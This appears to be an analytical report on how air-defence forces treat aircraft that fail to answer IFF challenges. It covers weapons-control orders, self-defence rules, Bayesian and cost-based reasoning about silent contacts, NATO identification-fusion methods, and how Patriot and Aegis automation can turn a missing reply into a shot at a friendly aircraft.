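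Missiles are an exception. Under both weapons free and weapons tight, a unit directly threatened by a missile of any type, friendly or hostile, may normally engage it. Authority to fire on missiles is also often held at a lower level. A sector commander or higher normally holds it for enemy aircraft, but individual missile batteries may hold it for ballistic missiles, and short-range units may hold it for cruise missiles and drones. If a system wrongly classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, a unit can therefore be free to fire without a hostile identification and without approval from a senior officer who might have questioned the classification.

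### One silent aircraft under three sets of orders

An example shows how the label and the order combine. A jet is flying at 250 metres per second toward an air base that a missile battery is defending. It is 60 kilometres from the base and 10 kilometres outside the approved return route. It has not answered two Mode 5 challenges or a radio call, and the battery has received no position report over the data link. The jet is friendly and has had an electrical failure, but the battery's crew does not know that.

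The battery uses the following matrix, which is invented and much simpler than a real one:

1. Does any positive evidence show that the aircraft is friendly? If so, label it a friend.
2. Does any positive evidence show that it belongs to the enemy? If so, label it hostile.
3. Is it keeping to an approved route, height and time? If so, label it an assumed friend.
4. Has it committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent, as the rules of engagement define them? If so, label it hostile. If not, label it unknown.

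The answer to the first three questions is no. The aircraft is heading for the base, but returning friendly aircraft do the same, and course alone does not count as hostile intent under these rules of engagement. The matrix therefore classifies the aircraft as "unknown". The battery may fire at weapons free, but not at weapons tight or weapons hold.

A commander who expects a large raid might replace the fourth question with a simpler rule that any aircraft that gets this far is hostile. JP 3-01 permits such a rule because the jet has left its route and nobody has positively identified it. The aircraft and the evidence are unchanged, but the battery may now fire under weapons tight as well.

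| Position of the silent jet | Matrix | Label | Weapons free | Weapons tight | Weapons hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the route | First version | Unknown | May fire | May not fire | May not fire |
| Outside the route | Stricter version | Hostile | May fire | May fire | May not fire |
| On the route | Either version | Assumed friend | Depends on the rules of engagement | May not fire | May not fire |

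Self-defence is an exception to every "may not fire" in the table, and a superior can order a shot under weapons hold. The middle row, "weapons tight", matters most for judging a real incident. That order protects a silent aircraft only as well as the matrix does, so an investigator who knows the weapons order but not the identification criteria cannot tell whether a crew broke the rules.

"May fire" also permits firing without requiring it. Under centralised control, which the Joint Chiefs describe as normal for engaging aircraft, the battery must ask a higher headquarters for permission to fire at each track. Under decentralised control, the headquarters monitors the battery and steps in only when necessary, for instance to stop an attack on a friendly aircraft. If the battery loses all contact with its headquarters, its commander decides alone, within the rules and orders already received.

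In the example, the jet would need four minutes to reach the base. The battery must fire before then, but it probably has time to try another radio frequency or ask whether another radar has tracked the aircraft since take-off. The Joint Chiefs tell units to take every opportunity that time allows to resolve doubts about a track before firing.

### Safe-passage routes and engagement zones

A silent aircraft may depend on procedural identification, so planners have to set airspace rules that its pilot can follow. They set up minimum-risk routes to guide returning aircraft through the defences, and specify where pilots should turn their IFF equipment on and off. According to the Navy manual, forces can also combine safe-passage procedures with Mode 3/A codes, so an aircraft whose encrypted mode has failed may still be able to send a code while following its route.

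The Joint Chiefs warn that enemy aircraft may attack through friendly corridors, and they suggest placing fighters to inspect returning strike formations for enemies following them. These fighters can also help a friendly aircraft that does not answer, because a pilot alongside can look at what a missile crew sees only as a track.

During intense operations, headquarters may issue several revisions of the airspace control order, which lists the routes and times in force. A pilot who took off with an earlier version can follow it exactly and still appear to be breaking the rules. NATO wants headquarters to send out each order well before it takes effect and to pass on changes as soon as possible, but a pilot already in the air needs a working radio or data link to receive them.

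Planners also divide the airspace into engagement zones, which determine which weapon is normally responsible for a threat. Surface-to-air missiles are responsible in a missile engagement zone, and fighters in a fighter engagement zone. In a joint engagement zone, both can operate at the same time.

The joint zone is the most demanding for identification. The Joint Chiefs consider it appropriate only when commanders are highly confident in the shared air picture and have enough control over aircraft to keep missiles from targeting friendly fighters. Yet one reason they give for using it is a threat from low-flying cruise missiles so serious that every available weapon must be able to fire, despite some risk to friendly aircraft. Such a threat can also make the air picture harder to trust.

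At sea, the missile zone usually moves with the aircraft carrier or other ship it protects, so a returning pilot has to know the zone's current position. NATO normally keeps naval fighter and missile zones separate, with a crossover zone between them. It allows fighters and missiles to share airspace only when the air picture and communications are reliable and coordination is of a high standard. Another method puts a protection zone around each friendly ship and aircraft, which requires the force to know where they all are. This is harder when one has stopped reporting.

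Corridors do not reliably protect aircraft from gunners who aim by eye, because these gunners often have no ready way to tell where a corridor's boundary runs. The Joint Chiefs therefore recommend placing friendly corridors, where possible, out of range of friendly units that identify aircraft only by sight.

### The right of self-defence

All three weapons orders leave a unit's right of self-defence intact. An American unit commander has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. If time and circumstances permit, the unit should first try to calm the situation. The force it uses must be proportional, which the Joint Chiefs define as enough to respond decisively, even if that exceeds the force of the attack.

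An unanswered IFF challenge is not in itself a hostile act. An aircraft that releases a weapon at a ship has committed one, however its track is labelled. Hostile intent is harder to judge because the crew must infer it before the attack, from evidence such as course, speed and any response to warnings. The same silent aircraft could seem threatening to a crew directly in its path and only unidentified to a crew some distance away.

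JP 3-01 also extends self-defence to other American forces in the vicinity and to anyone else named in the mission's rules of engagement. The U.S. Air Force is more cautious, saying that the right may or may not extend to the defence of others and that crews should check the operation's special instructions. For an American battery stationed beside an allied air base, those instructions could determine whether it may protect the base while at weapons hold.

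This makes weapons hold less absolute than it appears. A crew that believes it is under attack does not have to work through the identification matrix before firing. If a false track or mistaken classification caused that belief, the crew may fire on a friend in good faith, even under the most restrictive order available.

### Accepting weaker identification to stop a raid

Commanders can also loosen the identification requirement. The Joint Chiefs describe combat identification as a balance between confidence in the method and the risk of a mistake. Their example is a defence facing many simultaneous attacks by aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly carrying weapons of mass destruction. The defence may then have to accept less certain ways of identifying enemies, and a higher risk of friendly fire, to reduce the chance that a "leaker" (an attacker that gets through the defences) reaches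 its target.

This passage lets a commander adopt something close to the assumption of hostility, but only in particular circumstances. The Joint Chiefs set no figure for how large a raid must be or how many friendly losses would be acceptable. They do require especially clear lines of command and rules of engagement when decisions to fire pass to lower levels. That requirement is sensible, but it gives no guidance on when the danger has passed and the stricter criteria should return.

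NATO's doctrine also makes accepting risk in the airspace a command responsibility. In its sample table of acceptable risks, the entry for danger to civil aviation from any military system is "none", and the time to accept such a risk is "never".

### How NATO limits the use of IFF data

NATO doctrine is more explicit about IFF than the Joint Chiefs' doctrine. Electronic interrogation is NATO's main means of identification, but crews cannot rely on it alone and should check its results against at least one other source. A silent contact would therefore need further evidence before a crew called it hostile. NATO's description of procedural identification also omits the American sentence about assuming hostility and leaves the criteria to the plan for the operation.

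NATO also restricts the Mode 5 final challenge, which can draw a reply from a transponder in standby. Commanders must control its use tightly, and it "must not form part of the combat ID decision process". Crews may use it only to prevent friendly fire, and as little as possible. The restriction makes sense if the crew has already decided on other grounds that the target is hostile. A reply can then stop the shot, but another silence does not strengthen the case for firing. If crews used the challenge earlier, they might treat the second silence as confirmation of the first. They would also make friendly aircraft transmit after their pilots had chosen to stay silent.

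Mode 5 is NATO's entry standard for aircraft and ships joining an operation, and the alliance describes Mode 4 as obsolete. But two members recorded reservations in the same document. Denmark had not yet fitted Mode 5 to all its air force and navy platforms and radars, and the Netherlands was still introducing it. In a mixed force, a missing Mode 5 reply may therefore come from an ally that has not finished installing the equipment. The Joint Chiefs also advise planners to prepare for a "patchwork" of identification systems when several nations operate together.

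These differences matter when American units serve in an allied force. Their commanders should follow multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified, and if the Secretary of Defense approves, they follow the multinational commander's rules of engagement. They always keep the American right of self-defence. An American and an allied battery may therefore share most of their rules but differ over when a silent aircraft is threatening enough to shoot down.

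### When IFF is unreliable across a whole theatre

Most of these rules assume that IFF works for most friendly aircraft. In November 2001, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a senior Pentagon body that reviews military needs, ordered procedures for a theatre in which Mode 4 was not working normally. The Air Land Sea Application Center (later renamed ALSSA) produced them as *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), which the services approved in December 2002, three months before the invasion of Iraq.

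Its executive summary suggests that commanders across the theatre could change the identification matrix and the rules of engagement, rely more on data links, redraw the engagement zones, and put more emphasis on the procedures aircraft follow when returning to friendly airspace. Each change would make the decision to fire depend less on a Mode 4 reply. For example, a data link could supply another form of positive identification, and a redrawn zone could keep missile batteries away from a busy return route.

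The procedures also list the main weapon systems that an abnormal Mode 4 environment would affect and give tactics for each. They cover the whole theatre as well as individual crews because a single battery can repeat a challenge or call another unit but cannot move the return routes or change the criteria that every other battery is using.

Mode 5 has since replaced Mode 4, so the 2002 procedures are now mainly of historical interest, but forces still need a substitute when cooperative identification is lost. NATO's 2024 doctrine lists that loss, which covers both IFF replies and the positions aircraft report over data links, among the contingencies an airspace plan should cover. If a commander leaves the matrix unchanged after such a loss, many more friendly aircraft will be identified by their routes and behaviour alone.

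## How much evidence a missing reply provides

A missing IFF reply makes it more likely that a contact is an enemy, but often not likely enough to justify firing. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often enemy aircraft stay silent than friendly ones. The probability that a silent contact is an enemy also depends on how common enemies are among all contacts. Where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemies, most silent contacts may still be friendly.

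### Bayes' rule for a silent contact

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a contact that must be either a friend or an enemy and has not replied, it reads

P(enemy | silent) = P(silent | enemy) × P(enemy) ÷ [P(silent | enemy) × P(enemy) + P(silent | friend) × P(friend)]

The vertical bar means "given that". The terms are:

- **P(enemy) and P(friend)**, the prior probabilities: the shares of enemies and friends among such contacts before anyone sends a challenge.
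- **P(silent | enemy)**: the chance that an enemy gives no valid reply.
- **P(silent | friend)**: the chance that a friend gives none, for instance because of a dead transponder or a wrong key.
- **P(enemy | silent)**, the posterior probability: the chance that a contact is an enemy once it has failed to reply.

Ralston (1999) applied this reasoning to combat identification in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, a paper written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon. In his example, which uses invented figures, 40% of friends and 90% of enemies give no reply. The table applies these rates to 1,000 contacts.

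| Friends among all contacts | Silent friends | Silent enemies | Chance that a silent contact is an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 450 | 69% |
| 90% | 360 | 90 | 20% |
| 99% | 396 | 9 | 2% |

The equipment and the chance that an enemy stays silent are the same in every row. In the middle row, four out of five silent contacts are friends, but a crew that knows only that 90% of enemies don't reply might conclude that a silent contact is 90% likely to be an enemy.

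Dividing P(silent | enemy) by P(silent | friend) gives the likelihood ratio, here 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25. It measures the strength of the evidence separately from the prior. Bayes' rule then becomes a multiplication of odds:

odds of an enemy after the silence = odds before × likelihood ratio

With 90% friends, the odds of an enemy before the challenge are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 2.25 makes them 2.25 to 9, or 1 to 4, which is the 20% in the table. The ratio for a positive reply is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or one sixth, because Ralston assumes that 10% of enemies produce one. A positive reply would cut the chance of an enemy from 10% to 1.8%. In his example, a reply is therefore stronger evidence of a friend than silence is of an enemy.

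### Why friendly reliability matters most

A 40% silence rate among friends is high. In the earlier invented example of a four-link IFF exchange, about 6% of friends still gave no usable reply after two challenges. If every enemy stays silent, the likelihood ratio is about 16. If only 2% of friends were silent, it would be 50. The table shows the chance that a silent contact is an enemy in each case.

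| Friends among all contacts | 40% of friends and 90% of enemies silent | 6% of friends and all enemies silent | 2% of friends and all enemies silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 20% | 65% | 85% |
| 99% | 2% | 14% | 34% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 2% | 5% |

When a force's transponders are well maintained, a missing reply is strong evidence that a contact is hostile if half of all contacts are enemies, but weak evidence if only one in a thousand is. Traffic was similarly lopsided in Iraq in 2003, when, according to SpaceNews, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles.

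Better encryption makes IFF replies harder to fake, but this mainly makes a reply more trustworthy and adds little to the evidence from a missing one. If no enemy could produce a false reply, Ralston's ratio would rise only from 2.25 to 2.5, and the 20% in the first column would become 22%. For a missing reply to be much stronger evidence, friendly aircraft have to answer more reliably. Halving the share of them that fail to reply would double the ratio to 4.5 and raise the 20% to 33%.

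### When the costs of error justify a hostile label

The right response to an unidentified aircraft depends on what is at stake as well as on the probability that it is hostile. A 20% chance of an enemy might be too low to justify firing over a training area but too high to ignore near an aircraft carrier.

Suppose the crew has only two labels, hostile and friendly, and shoots at everything it labels hostile. Let S be the cost of shooting a friend and M the cost of missing an enemy, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Labelling a silent contact hostile then has an expected cost of S × P(friend | silent). Labelling it friendly has an expected cost of M × P(enemy | silent). The hostile label is cheaper when

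P(enemy | silent) ÷ P(friend | silent) > S ÷ M

The left side is the odds after the silence, which equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Rearranging gives a threshold that the evidence must exceed:

likelihood ratio > [P(friend) ÷ P(enemy)] × [S ÷ M]

With 90% friends and Ralston's ratio, the condition is 2.25 > 9 × S ÷ M, so silence alone justifies a hostile label only if missing an enemy is more than four times as bad as shooting a friend. With 99% friends, missing an enemy must be more than 44 times as bad. With equal numbers of friends and enemies, silence is enough as long as shooting a friend is less than 2.25 times as bad as missing an enemy.

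This calculation puts numbers on the contrast that the Office of Technology Assessment drew between defending a carrier and defending a broad territory. If a carrier's commander considers missing an attacker ten times as bad as losing a friend, and 90% of contacts are friends, the commander should treat silence as hostile. A commander with more defences behind the first layer might consider the two errors equally bad, and should then ask for more evidence unless enemies make up at least 31% of contacts. But if 99% of contacts are friends, missing an attacker would have to be 44 times as bad as losing a friend to justify assuming hostility, so even the carrier's commander should ask for more evidence.

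### Ranking the combinations of four sensors

A crew rarely has only an IFF result. Ralston adds three other sources: visual observation, a data network such as Link 16, and non-cooperative target recognition, which identifies an aircraft without its cooperation. He treats them all as sensors that can indicate a friend or an enemy, or give an inconclusive result. His invented probabilities give the following likelihood ratios, where a ratio above 1 is evidence of an enemy.

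| Source | Indicates a friend | Indicates an enemy | No reply or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | 0.17 | not possible | 2.25 |
| Visual observation | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
| Target recognition | 0.25 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Data network | 0.07 | 4 | 3 |

An undecided observer provides no evidence either way, because friends and enemies are equally likely to leave the observer unsure. The network in this example recognises 70% of friends, so an undecided result from it is stronger evidence of hostility than a missing IFF reply.

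IFF has two possible outcomes and the other three sources have three each, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. If the sources' errors are independent, their ratios multiply. A silent aircraft has a combined ratio of 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 270 if the other three sources all indicate that it is hostile. An aircraft that replies has a combined ratio of about 1/1,700 if the other three all indicate that it is friendly.

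A complete rule states, for each of the 54 combinations, whether to declare the contact hostile, so there are 2⁵⁴, or about 18 million billion, possible rules. Ralston reduces them to 55 by ranking the combinations from the highest likelihood ratio to the lowest. The first rule never declares a contact hostile. The second does so only for the top combination, which catches the most enemies for each friend it endangers. Each later rule adds the next combination, until the last declares every contact hostile. For each of these 55 rules, no other rule using the same sensors can engage more enemies without also shooting more friends.

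The rules form a curve when enemies engaged are plotted against friends shot, like the curves engineers use to compare a radar's detections with its false alarms. With the four sensors, a rule that correctly labels half the enemies also labels about 1% of friends hostile. Ralston then adds three more sources of evidence: whether the aircraft complies with airspace rules, where it came from, and whether it commits hostile acts. These reduce the share of friends labelled hostile to about 0.2%, although none of them is especially good evidence on its own.

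The choice of a point on the curve depends on the priors and on how bad each error is. Ralston uses five labels from an experimental Aegis system: hostile, unknown-assume enemy, unknown evaluated, unknown-assume friend, and friend. In general, only "hostile" leads directly to an attack. He assumes that 90% of contacts are friends and that labelling a friend hostile is the worst error. He treats moving a friend from "unknown-assume enemy" to "hostile" as nine times as bad as leaving an enemy at "unknown-assume enemy". Because there are also nine friends for every enemy, the threshold for "hostile" is 9 × 9 = 81.

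Only two of the 54 combinations exceed it. In both, the aircraft is silent and both the observer and the target-recognition system call it hostile. The rule labels just 13% of enemies and 0.06% of friends hostile. It labels another 65% of enemies and 4.4% of friends "unknown-assume enemy".

Among 1,000 contacts, about 65 enemies and 40 friends would be labelled "assume enemy", so nearly four in ten contacts with that label would be friendly. A silent aircraft would also get this label if the other three sources were undecided, because its ratio of about 7.4 exceeds the threshold of 6.3. A crew under weapons free that fired only at contacts labelled "hostile" would engage 13 enemies and fewer than one friend. If it also fired at every contact labelled "assume enemy", it would engage 78 enemies and about 40 friends.

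Ralston suggests that friends might make up 99% of contacts after several days of a successful air campaign. With that share, the threshold for declaring a contact "hostile" becomes 891. The strongest possible combination of evidence reaches only 270, so the best rule under his weighting of errors is never to declare a contact hostile. A contact with that combination would still be an enemy about 73% of the time, but that weighting requires at least 90%.

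He also tries capping each kind of serious error at 1% and giving no label when the evidence is too weak to meet the cap. Mediocre sensors can meet it, but they then leave a large share of contacts unidentified. A commander who chooses this approach still needs an order for what to do about those contacts.

The same method can test the doctrine's rule that a crew may assume a contact is hostile if nobody has positively identified it and it has broken an airspace rule. In Ralston's figures, 50% of enemies and 20% of friends appear to break the rules, a ratio of 2.5. Multiplying this by the ratio for silence gives 2.25 × 2.5 = 5.6. If 90% of all contacts are friendly, only 38% of those that meet both conditions would be enemies. Even that figure is too high if a single electrical failure can cause both the silence and the apparent violation.

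### Why a second silence may add almost nothing

If 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply to a challenge and enemy aircraft never reply, a first round of challenges to 1,000 friendly aircraft and one enemy leaves 20 silent friends and one silent enemy. The chance that a given silent contact is the enemy is then 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

Suppose the crew challenges the silent contacts again. If each of the 20 silent friends again had an independent 2% chance of staying silent, only 0.4 of them would be expected to do so, and the chance that a contact still silent is an enemy would rise to 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71%. But if all 20 have failed transponders, they will stay silent again, and the chance will remain 4.8% even after ten more challenges.

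Real cases lie between these extremes. How much evidence a second missing reply adds depends on the chance that a friendly aircraft that failed to reply the first time will fail again.

| Chance that a silent friend stays silent when challenged again | Chance of an enemy after two silences |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent failures) | 71% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 75% | 6% |
| 100% (dead transponders) | 4.8% |

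After a second silence, an enemy would be as likely as a friend only if at least 19 out of 20 friends who did not answer the first challenge answered the second. Repeating a challenge is still worthwhile, because a friend who answers is safe.

Two units can also count the same missing reply twice. One battery gets no reply, labels the aircraft suspect and shares the track over a data link. A second battery receives the label, sends its own challenge and gets no reply either. Its crew now seems to have two reasons for suspicion, but one dead transponder may explain both. If 90% of aircraft are friendly, then with Ralston's figures, double counting raises the calculated chance of an enemy from 20% to 36% without any new evidence.

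Ralston notes that an identification on a command network may itself rest on earlier electronic challenges, but he assumes negligible correlation between sensors to keep the example simple and lists partial correlation as a subject for further research. His results are therefore optimistic wherever sensors share a cause of failure. For example, the improvement from 1% to 0.2% of friends requires that all seven sources err independently. A second source helps most when a dead transponder would not affect it. In his figures, a single visual observation can multiply or divide the odds that an aircraft is an enemy by five.

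### NATO's method for combining identification data

NATO has standardised a similar method, the Identification Data Combining Process. Stroscher and Schneider, two engineers at the German company IABG, supported its development and built a prototype for a German air-defence control centre, which they describe in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (2000). The prototype converts each source's output into a set of probabilities, one for each kind of object the source can distinguish. It multiplies the sets together and applies priors that represent the expected mix of forces. It then uses a table of losses for each possible mistake to recommend the label with the lowest expected loss. The operator can see how it reached the recommendation.

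*Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018), a later account by an Airbus engineer, adds checks for contradictions. The system can alert the operator when two sources disagree strongly, or when the combined evidence points to a conclusion that the priors make very unlikely. It also switches to a different loss table when the alert state rises from peace to tension or when a contact enters a self-defence zone. The recommended label for a silent aircraft can therefore change from unknown to hostile without any new evidence about the aircraft. That is legitimate if the consequences of a wrong label really have changed, but the operator needs to know that the label changed because of the new loss table.

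The NATO method also has separate classes for own forces, enemy forces and neutral (non-aligned) contacts, so the computer can use each group's own rate of silence. Ralston counts neutrals as friends, which is a problem for IFF because an airliner never answers a military challenge. Suppose 100 contacts consist of 70 friendly military aircraft, 25 airliners and 5 enemies, and 10% of the friendly military aircraft are silent. The silent group then contains 7 military friends, 25 airliners and 5 enemies, so 14% of it is hostile. A crew that forgot the airliners would expect 5 enemies among 12 silent contacts, or 42%.

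Bodenmüller's treatment of ships also suggests a way to deal with failed transponders. Merchant ships carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity and position. His method has a separate class for ships whose transponder is not working or not fitted, so it does not infer directly from a missing broadcast that a ship is an enemy. A second table gives the chance that a friendly, neutral or enemy ship belongs to that class.

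The same structure would suit IFF. If 15 of the 20 silent friends have dead transponders and 5 missed one reply by chance, nearly all of the 5 will answer a second challenge and the 15 will not. The chance that a silent contact is the enemy then rises to 1 in 16, about 6%, and further challenges cannot raise it any higher. A computer that treated each silence as independent evidence would soon calculate a probability close to 100%.

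Such care is still needed. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), since replaced by a newer edition, has a chapter on combining sources that depend on one another. *Multistatic-Radar RCS-Signature Recognition of Aerial Vehicles* (2024), which combines several radars to recognise types of drone, still names conditional independence as its key assumption, meaning that once the type of drone is known, one radar's error does not help predict another's.

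Identifying one contact can also change the assessment of another. Schaub (2017), in *Joint Identification of Multiple Tracked Targets*, shows that identifying tracks together gives better results than identifying each separately. If a battery expects one friendly aircraft to return and detects two silent tracks, a sighting that confirms one as the expected friend makes the other more suspicious, even without new direct evidence about it.

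Some researchers use evidential reasoning, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory, instead of Bayes' rule alone. It lets a system assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. A missing reply, for instance, could support "an enemy, a neutral or a friend with a fault" as a whole. This makes it clearer how much is unknown, but someone must still decide how much belief to assign on the basis of a missing reply. Peri's *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* describes a US Navy-funded testbed at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that used both approaches to identify aircraft types. Research on evidential reasoning continues, for example in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026).

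### Where the probabilities and costs come from

All these methods need figures for how often each source is right, and Ralston expects those figures to be the hardest to obtain. A source's performance varies with the aircraft's range, height and angle, and he doubts that anyone could measure every case. He suggests a panel of experts as a stopgap.

Large simulations are another possible source of data. Logicon's *An Overview of How the IFFN Evaluation Testbed System will be Used* (1983) describes a plan to link a manned Patriot simulator in Texas to a simulated European air war run from New Mexico. The system would reproduce terrain, radio interference and communications failures, and record what crews did with each contact. Such trials can measure how often crews fail to recognise a friend under specified conditions, but the scenario's writers decide how the enemy behaves. Stroscher and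 Schneider found that live data differed from what the specifications suggested, and that only intensive testing could set the parameters properly.

The priors are also uncertain, because they can change within minutes. An estimate that 99% of tracks are friendly may be right for a week of patrols and badly wrong when a raid begins. The proportion can also vary by direction, so a theatre-wide average may not fit a track coming from an enemy airfield. Stroscher and Schneider report that imprecise inputs caused no problem when the sources were known and contributed at least something to identification. This is more reassuring when strong sources are combined than when a missing reply is the only evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 270, lowering the prior from 90% to 50% friends raises the probability of an enemy only from 97% to nearly 100%. With a ratio of 2.25, the same change raises it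 from 20% to 69%.

There is also no correct value for the harm a mistake would do. Ralston's considerations include the weapons an attacker may carry, the vulnerability of its likely targets, the effectiveness of other defences, and the military and political consequences of friendly fire. He accepts that commanders will have to judge some of these subjectively. Writing the numbers down at least lets other people challenge them, whereas a verbal rule such as "no reply means hostile" hides the same judgements. Krüger and Kratzke (2009), in *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification*, argue that users must also know how far they can rely on an identification before they act on it.

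An enemy may try to look like a friend, either by imitating a valid reply or by flying an approved return route. Ralston's assumption that 10% of enemies produce a positive IFF result allows for some of this. If that figure rose to 50%, the likelihood ratio for silence would fall from 2.25 to 1.25, and a positive reply would be only weak evidence that a contact was friendly. In that case, if 90% of contacts were friends, the chance that a contact was an enemy would be 12% after silence and 8% after a reply, compared with 10% before the crew sent a challenge.

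## How automated systems turn a missing reply into a decision to fire

In a Patriot battery or on an Aegis ship, a missing IFF reply affects the decision to fire through rules that people stored in the computer beforehand, sometimes months earlier. By the time an operator sees a hostile symbol, the software has combined the missing reply with the aircraft's speed, height, position and route. The operator may then have only seconds to work out which of these led the software to label the aircraft hostile.

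### From radar measurements to a ranked target

A Patriot battery keeps its tracks in a computer inside a truck-mounted control station. Aegis divides the work between a command-and-decision computer, which handles identities and threats, and a weapon-control computer, which schedules the missiles. Both systems carry out the steps in a similar order.

The radar measures range, bearing and elevation angle, each with a small error, and the computer estimates speed and direction from how they change. The first estimates are rough. At 50 kilometres, an angular error of a thousandth of a radian shifts the measured height by about 50 metres. With errors of that size, two measurements one second apart give a vertical speed with a typical error of √2 × 50, or about 71 metres per second, which can make a jet flying level at 250 metres per second appear to dive at 16 degrees. If the measurements are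 five seconds apart, the error falls to about 14 metres per second, or 3 degrees. Real trackers do better by combining many measurements, but their estimates are still least certain when a track is new, and a crew facing a missile cannot wait long for better ones.

The computer then classifies the track by comparing its flight with stored profiles. A ballistic missile falls steeply from a great height, and an anti-radiation missile flies fast toward the radar it is homing on, but other profiles overlap. The Department of the Army's *FM 44-85* (1997), a field manual for Patriot units, assigns Patriot to defend against every type of airborne threat, from very low to high altitude. It notes that cruise missiles have air-breathing engines similar to those of aeroplanes and may fly low, so speed and height alone may not distinguish one from a fast jet.

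Next, the system attaches the IFF result to the track and compares the track's position with the airspace plan, which the computer holds as three-dimensional volumes such as return corridors and restricted areas. It uses both to propose or assign an identity. One identity can cover several aircraft, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow units to report a formation as a single data-link track, with a field for the number of aircraft, if the aircraft keep a consistent spacing, speed and course. If a damaged friendly aircraft is flying close behind others, the group's identity may therefore hide its missing reply, or may be wrong for one of the aircraft.

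Once a track is eligible for engagement, the computer ranks it by urgency. The silent friendly jet from the earlier example is 60 kilometres from an air base and approaching at 250 metres per second. If an enemy bomber is approaching at the same speed from 120 kilometres away, the jet would arrive in four minutes and the bomber in eight. If both tracks are labelled hostile, the computer ranks the friendly jet first because it is closer to the base, which can direct the crew's attention to the wrong aircraft even though the ranking is correct for those labels.

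The system then recommends a shot or, in automatic mode, launches.

### Where the assumption of hostility enters

The most visible mechanism is a stored rule. Aegis crews write what the Navy calls doctrine statements, which tell the computer what to do with any track that meets certain conditions. An invented example is a rule that labels a track "assumed enemy" if it is within 40 kilometres, closing faster than 300 metres per second, outside every return corridor and without a valid IFF reply. An officer can read, test and switch off such a rule, but it applies to every matching track, including any friendly aircraft its writers failed to foresee.

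A rule can also become outdated. The commander's criteria for a hostile track may change between phases of a campaign, and the theatre command publishes the changes in the special instructions that accompany the daily air plan. Somebody then has to enter them in each system, and until that happens a crew can know the new criteria while its computer still applies the old ones.

A less visible method is scoring, in which software gives each piece of evidence a number of points, adds them up and labels a track hostile when the total passes a threshold. This is equivalent to Bayes' rule if the points are proportional to the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, because adding logarithms multiplies the ratios. With ten points for each factor of ten, Ralston's invented ratio of 2.25 for a missing reply gives 3.5 points, and the ratio of 2.5 for breaking an airspace rule gives 4. A silent aircraft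 off its route therefore scores 7.5.

The meaning of that score depends on where the count starts. If nine contacts in ten are friendly, the track should start at −9.5 points, which represents odds of 1 to 9. The total is then −2, which corresponds to the 38% chance of an enemy that Bayes' rule gave earlier. If the programmer starts every track at zero, which amounts to assuming that half of all contacts are enemies, the same evidence gives 7.5 points and an 85% chance.

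Software can also label a track "hostile" by elimination. Suppose it tests the track for evidence of a friend, then for evidence of a neutral, and labels everything left over "hostile". Any fault that keeps a reply from reaching the track, such as a broken interrogator or display software that loses the data, will then lead to a "hostile" label, even though no rule mentions missing replies. If the leftover label is "unknown" instead, the same fault leads to a request for more evidence, at least while the weapons order requires a hostile identification before firing.

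When a system classifies an aircraft as a missile, the crew may never consider whether the aircraft is friendly. Crews don't expect a missile to carry a transponder, so the missing reply gives them no reason to doubt the classification. If the supposed missile appears to be heading for the battery, the crew may also fire in self-defence, with less time to decide and often without asking a higher headquarters. In 2003 a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down. A useful safeguard is to test the missile classification, for instance by checking whether the track has ever flown level, turned or slowed down in a way that such a missile could not.

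Evidence that a target is friendly can also be missing when a system identifies targets by their radar and radio emissions. The Joint Chiefs report that, during intense attacks on enemy air defences, forces have mistakenly attacked their own side because nobody recognised its emissions as friendly. A library of known emitters can fail in the same way as a transponder exchange, because a friendly signal that is not in the library looks like further evidence of an enemy.

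### Automatic identification and automatic fire

Automatic identification, which the Joint Chiefs describe as having "no man in the loop", saves time for a busy crew but risks mistaken identity. The Joint Chiefs also tell commanders who delegate identification to check that the officer taking on the task can do it in real time. A crew that cannot keep up by hand may therefore have to choose between automatic identification and a growing number of unidentified tracks.

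The Army's 1997 manual instructs Patriot crews to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode, which does not require a person's order to fire. Crews normally engage aircraft in semi-automatic mode, which does. This division is sensible as long as the software classifies targets correctly. If it classifies an aircraft as a missile, the system can fire on that aircraft without a person's order.

*Army of None* (Scharre, 2018), by a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of the first US directive on autonomous weapons, describes four settings for Aegis. The first three automate progressively more of the engagement, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship. In the fourth, "Auto-Special", the ship automatically fires at any track that meets the conditions the crew has stored, unless someone stops it. The conditions can be narrow. For example, a captain might allow automatic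 fire only at very fast, low tracks coming from one direction, and leave everything else to semi-automatic engagement.

| Identification | Firing | What a person still decides about a silent friend |
|---|---|---|
| By the crew | Semi-automatic | The label and the shot |
| By the software | Semi-automatic | The shot, usually on the basis of the software's label |
| By the crew | Automatic | The label, which may set off the shot |
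| By the software | Automatic | Whether to intervene in time |

The second row describes less than full human control, even though a person presses the button. Whether that person adds protection depends on what he or she can find out first.

### What an operator can check in the time left

In the earlier example of an aircraft coming over the horizon at 300 metres per second, the crew had 45 seconds to identify it and decide whether to fire. Suppose reading the track's history of height and speed takes 5 seconds, and confirming that the interrogator sent a challenge and is receiving replies from other friends takes another 5. Asking a neighbouring unit what it sees takes 15 seconds, and calling the pilot by radio and waiting for an answer takes 20. The four checks take all 45 seconds, leaving the crew no time to discuss the results.

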